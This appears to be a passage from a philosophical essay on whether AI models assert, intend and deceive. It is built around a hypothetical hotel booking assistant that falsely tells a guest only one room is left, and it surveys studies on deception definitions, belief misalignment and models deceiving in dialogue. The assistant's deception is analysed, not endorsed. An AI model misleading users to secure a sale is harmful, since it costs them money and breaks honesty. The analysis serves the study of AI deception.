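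The hotel may also have made the assertion. Stone and Stojnić cite philosophers who argue that the people who design and run an automatic system can speak through it, much as a bank speaks through a form letter. Stone and Stojnić doubt that this works for chatbots, since no designer decided what a given answer should convey. Their objection is fair if assertion depends on intention, but weaker if it depends on commitment. A hotel that employs a front-desk clerk has to stand by much of what he tells guests, including sentences the manager never heard. On Brandom's account, then, the false sentence could be the hotel's assertion even if it isn't the assistant's.

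### Moore's paradox in twelve models

Language models may at least have learned the rules of assertion. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) reports Reto Gubelmann's view that a linguistic community's norms leave traces in training data, and that a model can in principle learn them. Gubelmann offers this as an account of how words get their meaning. In another paper, he argues that speech acts are beyond language models for now. The two positions are compatible because learning the rules of a practice is different from taking part in it.

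In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models have learned these rules, using a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts that it is raining represents herself as believing it, and this speaker then denies believing it. The oddness disappears if she is only reading the first part aloud.

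The researchers tested eleven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They built sentences from 200 simple statements, told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely said each sentence, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Most models ranked the sentences as people do. They accepted "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" most often, the Moorean version ending "but I don't believe that" less often, and the contradiction ending "but it isn't" least often. Rewording the Moorean version generally did not make it more acceptable.

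In another test, a teacher asks each pupil to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment, so Robin is merely reading aloud the sentence "The side gate is closed." The table shows how much this setting changed the share of "yes" answers on average, in percentage points.

| Robin's sentence | Model reasons before answering | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, with the first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
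| Ordinary ("but that's okay") | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, with a first half that is not on the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that") | −4 | +10 |

The models were therefore responding mainly to whether Robin was asserting or reading, and not just to the classroom setting.

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about Robin's mind. For each of twelve situations, a model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. It also did the reverse, rating how likely each situation was, given the sentence. A listener who reasons about the speaker connects the two sets of ratings by the rule

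P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, hearing her say it should rule that situation out.

In one situation, Robin has good evidence for a statement but believes it is false, like a visitor who has read the safety report on a glass walkway and still expects it to break. Most of the models answered that Robin would follow her belief and deny the statement, and would not utter the Moorean sentence. But when they started from the Moorean sentence, many of the same models included this situation among those she might be in. These mismatches were more common when the models reasoned before answering. In the earlier tests, Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of the written reasoning from the Qwen models and Claude Haiku. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned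 the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

The study gives good evidence that models have learned a lot about how people treat assertions. It can't show whether a model asserts anything itself, because every question was about Robin, including the one about which sentences a speaker would choose. A model could know how assertion works without asserting anything, just as a football fan can know all the rules without ever having played. The mismatches don't show that models don't assert, either, since people may also find a Moorean sentence odd without working out what the speaker believes. The sentences were all in English and followed templates, and Zheng and colleagues note that larger commercial models might behave differently.

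A more direct test would examine how an assistant treats what it has already said. Suppose it has told a user that only one room is left, and she replies, "Then we'll take three." A clerk in that position would have to refuse or correct himself. If the assistant writes "Certainly, three rooms" without comment, it is not treating its earlier sentence as a commitment.

### Speech as part of a longer task

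Frankish considers the objection that people, too, might only be playing the chat game. He concedes that if we had only their speech as evidence, this interpretation might predict it just as well. We credit people with more desires because their speech is part of a much larger body of behaviour. A clerk who wants a customer to book also reaches for the key, asks for a card, and stops talking about rooms once the customer has paid. The case against richer desires in language models therefore depends heavily on the models doing nothing but chat.

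That was a fair description of the chatbots he tested, but many language models now use tools in long tasks. They search records, run programs, send messages, check the results and try again. Frankish notes that no steps lead into the chat game from perception or out of it to non-verbal action. An assistant that can look up rooms and book them has something like both kinds of step.

Suppose a hotel asks an AI assistant to fill its rooms for a conference. Over a week, the assistant checks the records every hour, lowers some prices, writes to past guests, tells a few of them that one room is left, and stops when the last room is booked. We could predict most of this behavior, including when the assistant stops, from a desire to fill the hotel, but hardly any of it from a desire to play the chat game. By Dennett's rule, a model that behaves this way at least partly meets Frankish's condition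 for granting people richer desires. A week of hotel business involves much less than a human life, so it supports correspondingly few desires.

The assistant does all this by producing more text, just as people act by moving their bodies, but we predict better by seeing how the words connect with everything else. Stone and Stojnić are more sceptical. Extra instructions, retrieved documents and "agentic" processing may constrain what a model writes, but in their view the model gets no better at recognising what a user needs, and the same reward model still guides the result. They think it is harder to ascribe communicative intentions to such systems, because the basis of their choices becomes less transparent.

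Their objection is persuasive about intentions that concern the guest's mind. An assistant could aim to fill the hotel and send whatever text has tended to go with full hotels, without considering what guests will believe. We could say that it aims to make a guest believe one room is left only if its behaviour varied with her beliefs. If she writes that she has just seen four rooms on the hotel's website, an assistant with this aim would drop the claim or try to explain the four rooms away. An assistant that repeats the same claim is probably not tracking her beliefs. Long tasks can therefore give us good grounds for calling an output intentional under the description "secured the booking", while it remains doubtful whether the output is intentional under "gave the user the belief that one room was left".

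### Whether a reward supplies a desire

We might also look for a desire in how the model learned. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, discuss reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and a reward function scores the results. They use the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, which says that an agent acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if it wants the outcome, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. They suggest that a program can count as wanting an outcome if its reward function directly rewards that outcome. They apply this even to "model-free" programs, which learn by trial and error and, after training, look up an action for each situation without planning. They argue that people also act on purpose from habit, without deliberating first.

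Ashton and Franklin wrote about reinforcement learning in general, but developers also use it to train chatbots. Frankish regards this stage as coaching in the chat game, because human testers reward the replies they prefer. Rewarding text that people approve of fits his claim that the model wants only to play. But developers can also reward a model for completing a task, such as fixing a program or making a booking. That outcome lies outside the conversation, so by Ashton and Franklin's argument, the model would want something that is not a move in the chat game.

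Frankish could reply that the model still has no needs. But he traces our own needs and desires to our nature as living things that must survive and reproduce. If natural selection helps explain why people want to persuade one another, we need a reason why a history of rewards could not give a model aims. One possible reason is that people have present needs, such as hunger, whereas the model loses nothing if the hotel stays empty. But Frankish is willing to ascribe a desire to play to a chess computer, which also loses nothing if it is beaten.

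The argument from reward also has weaknesses. Developers apply the reward during training, and the network is usually fixed by the time the assistant answers a guest. The reward is then a past cause of whatever aims the assistant has, and those aims may differ from what the developers rewarded. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, for example, but people want foods such as cake rather than energy itself. Similarly, a model that developers rewarded for bookings might have come to aim at something that usually accompanied bookings, such as short conversations.

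A reward also doesn't supply the belief that Duff's definition requires. A program might have come to say "Only one room is left" often just because the sentence had earned rewards, without having any belief about its effect on guests. The comparison with habit is also doubtful. Ashton and Franklin take it from the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who thinks that somebody acting from habit must have consciously formed a relevant intention at some time. A program that learned by trial and error has presumably never done so.

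### Network, session or character

To judge whether something was done intentionally, we have to identify the agent, and with a language model there are several candidates. The same network may answer guests for one hotel that tells it to press for bookings and for another that tells it never to. If the network were the agent, it would both have and lack the aim of pressing for bookings. That is a reason to choose something smaller, such as a single chat session, which Frankish mentions as a possibility. Shanahan gives a reason to choose something larger than the network, since only a larger system could check its words against the world. For the booking assistant, that system would include the software that looks up the records.

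Another candidate is the character the text portrays. Shanahan describes how developers can place before the user's question a hidden introduction that presents a conversation with "BOT, a clever and knowledgeable AI agent". The network then continues BOT's part as it might continue a play. A hotel can instruct its model to be Clara, a friendly receptionist. Clara, as portrayed, knows that four rooms are left, wants the booking, and lies. But a character can't take anyone's money. When a confidence trickster plays a bank clerk, the trickster, not the nonexistent clerk, deceives the victim.

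On a shallow theory of mind, the session and the character are less separate than they look, because a session has whatever aims predict its behaviour. If the session consistently does what Clara would do, in its bookings as well as its talk, it has Clara's aims. If it stops behaving like Clara as soon as the user changes the subject, only the character had those aims. In the original booking case, the best candidate for the agent is the session together with its look-up tool, because this is the smallest system that both had the record and wrote the sentence.

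Long tasks make even this choice difficult. If a task outlasts one session, the software may start another that continues from the first one's notes. Suppose the first session reads "4 rooms left" but writes "one room left" in its notes, and the second session writes to guests based on those notes. The second session by itself is in the same position as the assistant with the stale record, and nothing suggests that it misled anyone on purpose. But if the agent is the whole series of sessions, it had seen the true number.

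## Misleading as a means, as a side effect and as a known falsehood

Suppose the assistant in the original booking case can act on purpose. Agents rarely aim at everything they bring about, so we need a way to tell whether it was aiming at each result of its sentence, from the user's belief to her extra cost.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for intention. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

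Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the insurance, while the loss of the car is a *foreseen side effect*, an outcome the agent expects but does not need for its purpose.

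The test is for *means-end intent*. An agent intends an outcome in this sense when its reason for acting depends on bringing that outcome about. This covers the steps towards a goal as well as the goal. If a robot has to find beans, work the espresso machine and stop people switching it off before it can deliver a coffee, it intends each of these steps, because it would skip any step whose result was sure to happen anyway.

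### What the false number was worth

Suppose a booking is worth 10 to the assistant and nothing else matters to it. A user books with probability 0.6 if she believes that one room is left, and with probability 0.3 otherwise. She believes the false sentence with probability 0.9. If the assistant gives the true number, she never believes that only one room is left. The two replies then have these expected values:

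False reply: 10 × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 5.7

True reply: 10 × 0.3 = 3.0

To apply the test, we keep the true reply and supply, one at a time, the outcomes that the false reply would have produced.

| Outcome supplied with the true reply | Value of the true reply | As good as the false reply? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | No |
| The user's belief that one room is left | 5.7 | Yes |
| The booking | 5.7 | Yes |
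| The user's lost money | 3.0 | No |

The assistant intended the belief and the booking, but not the loss. If it had known about the cheaper hotel, the loss would still have been unintended, but it would have been a foreseen side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car. The loss would have been intended if the assistant earned something for every euro that a guest overpaid.

The value of 10 probably comes from the hotel's instruction to fill its rooms. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns that if an objective given to a model already explains its behaviour, that behaviour is not evidence that the model has a further objective of its own. This matters for predicting what the model would do at another hotel. But to judge this one output, we only need to know that the assistant acted on the goal, wherever the goal came from.

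### The formal definition

The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons and no single one is enough. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. The test can also give the wrong answer when a wanted outcome happens by luck. A spy signals to enemy submarines in order to send them into a minefield, but one submarine never receives the signal and wanders in anyway. The spy wanted this but did not cause it.

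The formal definition of Ward and colleagues handles both cases. A *policy* π is a rule that tells the agent what to do given what it observes, and a *setting* fixes everything that is left to chance. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if, for some alternative policy π′,

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* fixed in *W*]

where E[*U*] is the expected value to the agent. *Y* is a set of outcomes that includes the one we are asking about. *W* is a set of settings that includes the actual one, and in those settings we fix *Y* at the values it would have had under π. Finally, *Y* and *W* must be minimal, which means that nothing smaller would satisfy the inequality. This last condition keeps out idle extras, such as the charity newsletter that Alice receives after donating.

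To check the booking numbers, suppose chance decides which kind of user the assistant meets. 30% would book whatever they believed, another 30% would book only if they thought one room was left, and 40% would never book. In each group, 90% would believe the false sentence. With the true reply, only the first group books, which gives 3.0. To raise this to 5.7, we need to give the belief only to those in the second group who would have believed the false sentence. They make up 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 of all users and add 2.7. The user in the booking example is one of them, since she would otherwise have kept looking. So by the formal definition too, the assistant intentionally caused her belief.

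The definition gives an odd result for a user who would have booked anyway. She also believes the sentence, but her setting is not in the minimal *W*, so the assistant did not intentionally cause her belief. But the assistant could not tell the two users apart and sent both the same sentence for the same reason. A swindler who sends the same letter to a thousand people surely intends all of them to believe it. So the condition that excludes the wandering submarine seems to exclude too much here, at least if we want to know what the assistant was aiming at when it wrote the sentence.

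The user's loss does not meet the formal definition. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a causal path leads from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. The loss does not affect anything the assistant values, so no such path exists.

### A translation with two descriptions

Nobody can read these probabilities off a real model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, in which an investigator fixes an outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. They instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" once. Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It went on hinting when the user suggested an apple but agreed when the user had already suggested a banana, which is evidence that it intended the user to say "banana".

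Their test worked less well in another trial. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the researchers added the sentence "I already know how to make C-4" to the request, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make C-4, because it refused once she said she already knew how.

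Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. They compare this to the case of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, not knowing that it is his uncle. In the same way, GPT-4's output would have been intentional under the description "translated a French text" but not under "explained how to make C-4". Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, they allow that it may have instructed the user intentionally.

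Both explanations fit the same pair of replies. The booking assistant's replies could be ambiguous in a similar way. If an investigator adds "The user already thinks only one room is left" to its instructions, the assistant may switch to the true number because the user already holds the false belief and the falsehood is no longer needed, or because the added sentence draws its attention to her mistake.

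### Whether the assistant needed the belief to be false

The assistant intended the user to believe that one room was left, and this belief was false. It is less clear that the assistant intended the belief to be *false*. If the hotel had one room left, the same sentence would have been true and still worth 5.7. If we keep the true reply but make the user believe a different falsehood, such as that ten rooms are left, the reply is still worth only 3.0. The assistant's plan depended on her believing that one room was left, whether or not that was true.

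However, the verdict depends on how finely the investigator divides up the outcomes. If we treat "the user falsely believes that one room is left" as a single outcome, guaranteeing it also guarantees the belief, so the true reply rises to 5.7 and the assistant passes the simple test. The formal definition blocks this result if the investigator records the belief and its falsity separately, because the belief alone is then sufficient and the larger set isn't minimal. If the investigator records only whether the user ended up with a false belief, there is no smaller set, and the false belief counts as intended.

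Some plans work only if another party's belief is false. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a game in which one player sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a signal to a second player, who bets on the number. The first player usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can gain more if the bet is off by one. On those occasions it needs the second player to be wrong. A hotel has the same kind of plan if it feeds false prices to a competitor's software, hoping that the competitor will set bad prices. A seller who exaggerates scarcity usually doesn't need the claim to be false, and would be happy for it to be true.

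### Foot's cave and Bennett's bomber

A version of this problem arises in philosophical debates about killing. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as an end or as a means would be wrong. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill people who live nearby, may have a defence that is not available to a pilot who kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale.

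In "The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect" (1967), Philippa Foot imagines a party of cave explorers who will drown in rising water because a fat man is stuck in the only exit. They have a stick of dynamite, and they might claim that they intend only to blow him into small pieces and that his death is a side effect. Foot thinks this is ridiculous, and that supporters of the doctrine would agree. But if the supporters reply that the explosion and the death are too close to separate, they need to explain what counts as close. This is the *closeness problem*, the difficulty of saying when two descriptions are so close that intending one is intending the other.

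Jonathan Bennett made the problem harder in lectures he gave in 1980. He argued that the pilot who wants to break the enemy's morale needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over, and that if they then came back to life, his plan would have worked just as well. The means-end test gives the same result. The pilot would have no reason to fly if the enemy would believe in the deaths anyway, and deaths the enemy did not believe in would not help him. The test therefore implies that the pilot did not intend to kill anyone, which seems wrong.

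The assistant could offer the same kind of excuse, that it wanted only the belief and not its falsity. If anything, the two descriptions are closer here than in Foot's case. We can imagine a man surviving an explosion, but while four rooms are free, the belief that only one is free must be false. The assistant has the record, so presumably it knows this. But someone can intend one thing, knowing that in the circumstances it amounts to another, without intending both. A guest who takes what she knows to be the last room knows that this amounts to leaving the next traveller without one, but doing that is no part of her aim.

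Warren Quinn tried to do without a measure of closeness in "Actions, Intentions, and Consequences" (1989). He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further its purpose through their involvement, and whether that involvement harms them. The pilot who attacks morale involves the civilians in an explosion because their involvement serves his purpose, so it doesn't matter whether he strictly needs them dead. The pilot who attacks the factory gains nothing by involving the people who live nearby.

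Quinn's proposal deals with Bennett's pilot, but it doesn't help much with falsehood. The assistant deliberately involves the user, since its plan works through her belief, and she loses money as a result. But suppose only one room really is left, and the assistant says so to hurry her. She books and misses the cheaper hotel. The assistant told her the truth, but it involved her in its plan just as much, and her loss is the same. If overpaying for a room counts as a harm, Quinn's distinction puts honest and dishonest selling in the same category.

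In "War and Murder" (1961), Anscombe criticised the idea that people can choose their intentions by making a little speech to themselves about what they mean to be doing. On that idea, a servant could innocently hold the ladder for his burglar master, provided he told himself that he was only trying to keep his job. Her objection also applies to models that write out their working. If the assistant's working says "Aim: create a sense of urgency" and does not mention deceiving anybody, the assistant has still knowingly used a false number. To judge its intention, we have to look at what it did, what it knew and what its plan required.

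Her point rules out one bad way of drawing the line but doesn't establish where the line is. The law has a partial answer. Ward and colleagues note that their test captures only "direct" intent, and that a wider notion, "indirect" intent, also includes the almost certain side effects of what an agent directly intends. Someone who bombs a plane to claim the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers. By this standard the assistant intended a false belief, because the belief was certain to be false. But the standard would also count the user's loss as intended if the assistant knew about the cheaper hotel and was almost certain she would have booked there.

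We can avoid choosing between these answers by making two separate claims. The assistant's output was intentional under the description "gave the user the belief that one room was left", and the assistant knew that the belief was false. Together, these claims describe what was wrong, whether or not we add that the assistant thereby intended a false belief.

### Disbelief as a condition of its own

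The definition of deception that Ward and three co-authors published in 2023, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, has this structure. As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, a speaker deceives a listener about a claim if

1. the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision,
2. the listener believes the claim, and it is false, and
3. the speaker does not believe the claim.

The definition requires the speaker to intend to influence what the listener *does*. It does not require the speaker to intend to produce a false belief, so the closeness problem does not arise. By this definition, the assistant in the original case deceived the user, because it intentionally caused the booking and she falsely believed that one room was left, while the assistant did not believe it.

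In the stale-record variant, where four rooms are free but the record shows one, the means-end test gives the same numbers. The assistant still prefers that the user believe one room is free, telling her so is still worth 5.7, and replying "four" is still worth 3.0. The assistant intends her to have a false belief, but it doesn't deceive her, because it believes the claim itself.

Other researchers also treat knowledge as a requirement for deception. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), which models agents that reason about one another, defines a deceptive policy as one that "knowingly installs false belief" in its victim. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) requires the deceiver to mislead somebody while privately holding an accurate view of the facts, and urges researchers to use the word "deception" carefully when they can't establish both. Establishing both can be difficult because a change of context easily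 alters what a language model believes, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out.

The 2023 definition uses a behavioural account of belief. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false. The user meets both conditions, because she booked at once and would have kept looking if she had seen four rooms. But if the assistant writes "Only one room is left" whatever the record shows, and nothing else it does depends on the number, it has no belief about the rooms on this account. In the stale-record variant, it therefore doesn't believe what it says, and if it wrote the line to get the booking, it counts as a deceiver under the definition. This is a reasonable verdict on a speaker who would have said the same thing anyway, but it means that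 a record matching the statement clears the assistant of deception only if the assistant used the record.

As restated, the definition doesn't require the speaker to have caused the false belief. Suppose the user believes, from a travel blog, that the hotel has a pool, and she wouldn't book without one. The assistant knows there is no pool, but it offers her a free breakfast to win the booking and doesn't mention the pool. All three conditions hold, so by this definition it has deceived her about the pool, although it gave her no belief about it. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan for the view that letting someone continue in a false belief can be deception. If they are right, a finding of deception doesn't always mean that the agent intentionally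 gave anyone a belief.

Sahbane and colleagues also show why the intention to influence somebody should not count as deception by itself. They trained simple agents on the betting game and on a game in which a weak player may pretend to be strong to avoid an attack. One training method removed the link between the speaker's choice and the listener's decision, so the speaker had no incentive to influence the listener. This produced an honest player in the attack game, but the speaker learned nothing useful in the betting game, where it can gain only through the other player's bet. A second method checked each new policy against the whole definition of deception, rejected only the deceptive ones, and found the best honest policy in both games. The games are tiny, and the check goes through every possible setting, which would be impractical in a hotel. But they illustrate that a helpful answer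 and a deceptive one can both be intended to affect what the listener does.

### What people call intentional

Ordinary speakers call some side effects intentional, as well as ends and means. In "Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language" (2003), Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about helping it. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said that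 he helped it intentionally.

Neither effect passes the means-end test, because the chairman would have wanted the programme whatever happened to the environment. He resembles Anscombe's man at the pump, who knew about the poison and didn't care. Philosophers still disagree about whether Knobe's participants let their wish to blame the chairman distort their judgement, or whether the ordinary concept of intentional action is partly moral. Either way, if the assistant had known about the cheaper hotel and ignored it, many people would probably say it intentionally cost the user money.

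This *Knobe effect* also appears in some language models when they judge other agents. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested models on 80 short stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a beneficial one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Each model rated how intentionally the agent caused the effect, on a scale from 0 to 10, and did so 283 times for each story. The researchers tested every model before and after fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and suit human preferences. The table gives the average rating for harmful effects minus the average for beneficial ones.

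| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study that Raimondi and colleagues use for comparison, 22 people rated 20 of the same stories, giving harmful effects an average of 7.62 and beneficial ones 4.47, a gap of 3.15. The comparison is rough, since 283 answers from one model are not the opinions of 283 people. The models are also small by the standards of 2026.

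Raimondi and colleagues almost eliminated the gap in the three smaller models by replacing one layer's activity in the fine-tuned network with activity from the version before fine-tuning. They describe the effect as a bias and the replacement as a remedy, but equal ratings aren't necessarily correct. Before fine-tuning, Mistral gave 3.61 to harmful effects and 3.55 to beneficial ones, which may only mean that it barely processed the difference between the stories.

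The result matters because researchers often use one language model to judge the outputs of another. A human or machine judge that shows the Knobe effect may call an outcome intentional because it is bad. It is safer to ask the judge narrower questions, such as whether the assistant knew the number was false and whether it would have written the same sentence to a user who had already booked. Each answer can then count separately toward the verdict.

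People readily describe machines as lying and deceiving. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Markus Kneer compared judgements about a robot and a human who told the same falsehood. Participants were willing to say that the robot intended to deceive. They were about as willing to call its statement a lie as the human's, and they blamed it to a similar extent. This is good evidence that a hotel's guests will feel lied to, but not that the assistant has the belief or the aim that the word "lie" implies.

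### Judging by effects

Some researchers conclude that we should leave intent out. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a long survey of the field, propose a *functional* definition that they take from the study of animal signals. It says that a signal is deceptive if

1. the receiver's response brings the signaller an actual or potential benefit,
2. the response is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and
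3. what the receiver believes is out of line with what the signaller believes.

The third condition doesn't fit the aim of the definition very well. Chen and colleagues want to avoid assumptions about a system's mental states, but applying this condition requires knowing what the system believes. They add that the receiver's belief need not be false. Elsewhere, though, they summarise the definition as a test of whether signals systematically produce *false* beliefs that benefit the sender, which requires comparing those beliefs with the facts.

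Abdulhai and colleagues do compare the listener with the facts. They measure *belief misalignment*, which is how much further from the truth the listener is after a conversation than before it:

misalignment = (distance from the truth at the end − distance from the truth at the start) ÷ number of the speaker's messages

Suppose the user first thinks there is a 0.2 chance that only one room is left, and the assistant's single message raises this to 0.9. Since four rooms are free, her distance from the truth goes from 0.2 to 0.9, and the misalignment is 0.7. The formula does not use what the assistant believed or wanted.

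We need one more case to compare the approaches. The record shows four rooms left, but it is missing three late bookings, so there is only one. The assistant ignores the record and writes "Only one room is left" to hurry the user, and the sentence happens to be true.

| Case | 2023 definition | Functional definition, as stated | Functional definition, as summarised | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
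| Original: record four, really four | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | 0.7 |
| Stale record: record one, really four | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive | 0.7 |
| Lucky falsehood: record four, really one | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive | −0.7 |

The table assumes that the assistant believes its record and wants the booking. The stale-record row shows that a measure based only on effects gives the same score to an assistant that passed on the only information it had and to one that contradicted its information. The hotel can't tell from the score whether it needs to update its records, as in the first case, or change the assistant or its instructions, as in the second.

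Chen and colleagues offer a partial remedy. To avoid calling every convenient error deception, they ask for three observable signs of strategy. The signal should become more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, recur in similar situations, and affect what the receiver believes and does. An assistant that reports its records would fail the first test, because its answers follow the record whether or not the number is useful, while one that says "one" mainly to hesitant users would pass. But asking whether a signal depends on its usefulness is very close to asking what the assistant was aiming at, so this version of the functional definition brings back much of means-end intent.

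Belief misalignment catches a speaker who misleads with true statements or by leaving things out, which a count of false sentences would miss. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate 60 conversations between models for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with the ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.738 for the next best measure and 0.609 for a count of falsehoods. In at least one of the four tasks, in which a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, the seller's instructions listed the house's true features. If the speaker always knows the facts, any misleading is done knowingly, so agreement with human ratings can't show that people would judge the same way a speaker who misleads because of a stale record.

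The same study reports that eight models, none of them told to deceive, behaved deceptively in about 26% of turns. That figure appears to come from a simpler measure, in which another model labels each message as deceptive or not, because scores on that measure average 26% across the four tasks. Neither measure establishes that a quarter of the messages had a deceptive aim. This may not matter for training. Abdulhai and colleagues trained one model with a penalty for belief misalignment, which was 77.6% lower than in an ordinary instruction-trained version (0.11 compared with 0.49). The average task score also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. A developer who wants a model to mislead fewer users can reasonably use such a penalty without deciding what the model intends.

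A legal prohibition can also depend on a technique's effects. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, describe the European Union's AI Act as prohibiting AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort behaviour materially and cause significant harm. Article 5 is more precise, covering techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting what people do by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that distortion was the objective. But the techniques must be subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", so purpose can still matter.

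In the stale-record variant, the false number had the effect of making an informed choice impossible, but it is hard to call an accurate report of an outdated record a purposefully deceptive technique. If the hotel knew that its records always lagged and kept them that way because scarcity sells rooms, that description would fit the hotel much better than the assistant. The ban would probably not cover the booking example anyway, because Article 5 also requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, and the user lost only the difference between two hotel prices.

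### Lying without aiming to deceive

An assistant can lie without intending to deceive, and it can also deceive people without lying. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) classifies statements by whether the speaker believes them and whether they are true. Its example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Pablo's captors want to know where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo names the cemetery, believing that Ramon is somewhere else. Ramon happens to be in the cemetery, and Pablo's answer leads to Ramon's death.

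| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker believes it | Objective truth | Erroneous truth (the stale record) |
| Speaker does not believe it | Erroneous lie (Pablo's answer; the lucky falsehood) | Objective lie (the original booking case) |

Under this scheme, Pablo lied. He didn't deceive his captors about where Ramon was, since what they came to believe was true, but he was trying to. Some people wouldn't call his statement a lie, because the dictionary definition requires the statement to be false. Icard and colleagues treat a mismatch between a speaker's belief and his words as a proxy for dishonesty, and their model doesn't represent an intention to deceive.

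A speaker can knowingly say something false without intending to deceive anyone. Philosophers discuss the example of the *bald-faced lie*, in which, for instance, a witness who is afraid of the defendant denies seeing a crime, although everyone in court has watched a recording of him seeing it. He wants his denial on the record, but he doesn't expect anyone to believe it and isn't trying to convince them. Many philosophers think he is still lying, and if they are right, lying doesn't require an intention to deceive.

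The assistant could be in a similar position. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 for including the hotel's standard line, "Only one room is left at this price", and nothing for bookings or for giving the true number. The true reply would still be worth 0 even if we guaranteed that the user would believe one room was left after reading it, so the assistant didn't intend her to believe anything. It may still have lied to her, if it can make assertions and believed that four rooms were left. The 2023 definition wouldn't count this as deception by the assistant, because the assistant wasn't trying to influence her decision either, though the hotel that wrote the line and set the reward may have been.

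Now suppose the assistant wants the booking and writes, "Two other guests have booked this kind of room in the past hour." This is true, and the assistant believes it. But it chose the sentence because it knew the user would conclude that hardly any rooms were left, which it also knew was false. Checking each sentence against the hotel's records would reveal no error. By the means-end test, the assistant intended the user to hold that false belief, so it deceived her without lying.

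## How to find the description a model acts under

So far, we have assumed that the assistant in the booking example wanted the booking, or that it believed its record, and asked what followed. Investigators of a real assistant would have only the sentence it wrote, the record and a network of billions of numbers. To find out what it was doing on purpose, they can ask it, look inside the network, or change its circumstances and see whether it writes something else.

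### Asking for the reason

Asking the model why it gave an answer is the easiest method, but it can give a reason that had nothing to do with the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, explained its answers with how it produced them. They built a more readable stand-in for the network out of 30 million *features*, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. They traced how features led to an answer in the stand-in, then suppressed or strengthened features in the real model to check that its answer changed as expected.

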